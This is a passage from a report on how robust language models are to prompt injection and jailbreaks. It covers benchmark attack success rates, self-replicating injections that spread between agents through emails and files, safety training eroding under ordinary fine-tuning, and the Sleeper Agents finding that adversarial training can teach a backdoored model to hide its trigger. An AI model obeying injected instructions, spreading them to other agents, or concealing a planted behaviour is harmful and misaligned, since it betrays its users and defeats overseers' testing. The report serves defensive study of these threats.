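| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2 |

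Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another developer. Most of the others failed within 15 attempts between 24% and 53% of the time. Fable 5.1's remaining failures were mainly in computer use, where it failed within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

Separate classifiers for cybersecurity and biology sent 23% of the runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1's result partly reflects that model. This doesn't seem to explain the low rate, since attackers succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled. Anthropic had also turned off its safeguards specific to prompt injection, so users of its products should have more protection than the benchmark figures suggest. The comparison can't show what adversarial training contributed, because these models differ in many other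 ways.

The benchmark tests how well a model resists new attacks, but not how well it resists attackers who adapt to it. People wrote the attacks for other models, and nobody adjusted them to Fable 5.1. According to the system card, models that contestants targeted usually do worse on the resulting benchmark because many of the attacks are tailored to them, which suggests that adaptation matters. Anthropic therefore reports only models that were not targets in the contests. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also removes the results that would show how a model copes with attackers who have studied it.

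Fifteen attempts is also not much effort for an attacker. Five successes in 7,124 runs is a rate of 0.07% per attempt. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 1.0% after 15 attempts, which matches the measured rate, and about 50% after 1,000. The true figure for 1,000 is probably lower, because the weaknesses are concentrated in computer use. But even the search that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025 made up to 800 queries per scenario and could adapt after each one. Because the 1.0% rate comes from 15 fixed attacks and the 96% rate from up to 800 adaptive queries, comparing them doesn't show how much more robust Fable 5.1 is than Meta-SecAlign.

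### Injections that copy themselves

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a kind of prompt injection that makes a compromised agent copy the injected instruction into the emails or files it produces, where other agents may read it. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI compared the effect to a computer worm and saw no impact outside simulated tool calls.

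According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI found these attacks in June during the adversarial training of GPT-5.6, after giving its attackers the additional goal of making the model repeat the injection in its output. The published examples succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, so they are not evidence that GPT-5.6's training failed. They do show that robustness has to cover new goals as well as new wording, and that an attacker trained without this goal may never search for such attacks.

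When compromised agents can pass an injection to others, its success rate helps determine whether the attack spreads. Suppose each compromised agent passes the injection to 20 others, and it works on each of them 10% of the time. Each success then leads to two more on average, and the attack spreads. If training cuts the success rate to 4%, each success leads to only 0.8 more, and an outbreak compromises about five agents on average before dying out. Imperfect robustness can therefore stop an outbreak in this example if it keeps the success rate below 5%, but above that rate a few initial failures can turn into a large outbreak. Developers can also reduce the number of others each agent can reach. Cross reports that outside commentators advise limiting which agents can write to files or send messages.

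OpenAI's response is to make self-replication one of the goals that GPT-Red pursues when it attacks future models in training. According to CBINEWS, the company expects those models to resist such injections better. That seems likely for attacks resembling the ones GPT-Red finds, but it is unclear how many other goals nobody has thought to give it.

### Later changes to the model

Most of these studies attack a model exactly as its developers left it. In practice, customers fine-tune models for their own tasks, and developers keep training them. Training after the adversarial stage usually includes no attacks, so the model can lose its resistance to them.

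Fine-tuning on ordinary data can be enough to weaken a model's safety training. In a control experiment in *Attack via Overfitting*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) fine-tuned ten models on 52,000 everyday instructions and answers, after which the models complied with 39% of harmful requests on average. Llama 2 7B complied with 36%, compared with 4% after fine-tuning on only ten ordinary examples. The requests were direct questions without jailbreaks, so the fine-tuning had weakened the most basic part of the models' safety training. Xie and colleagues note that earlier studies also found that large harmless datasets can make models less safe.

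The ten models included GPT-4.1 and several open models, each with whatever safety training its developer had given it. None was trained with R2D2, MixAT or a similar published method, so the experiment doesn't show whether adversarial training survives fine-tuning better than ordinary refusal training does. Adversarial training might change a model more thoroughly and so be harder to undo, or it might depend on small adjustments that any further training disturbs.

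As a precaution, a developer who offers fine-tuning can use replay, which mixes stored attacks and correct responses into each customer's data, and then repeat the adaptive tests on the finished model. The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce either step, because anyone can download the weights and fine-tune them on their own.

Changes that involve no new training can also reduce robustness, as happened when MixAT was used without quantisation. Giving an agent a new tool creates another place for an attacker to hide instructions, and the earlier training may not have covered it.

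A developer's next model may improve in one respect and get worse in another. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model on the injection benchmark, but Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights and fewer safeguards, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version two months later. The contest results for Fable 5.1 may not hold for the new version, so evaluators have to repeat the attacks on each release.

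Repeated attacks can still miss behaviour that appears only under conditions the testers don't know about. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) found in *Sleeper Agents* that adversarial training can leave a planted behaviour in place and teach the model to hide it better.
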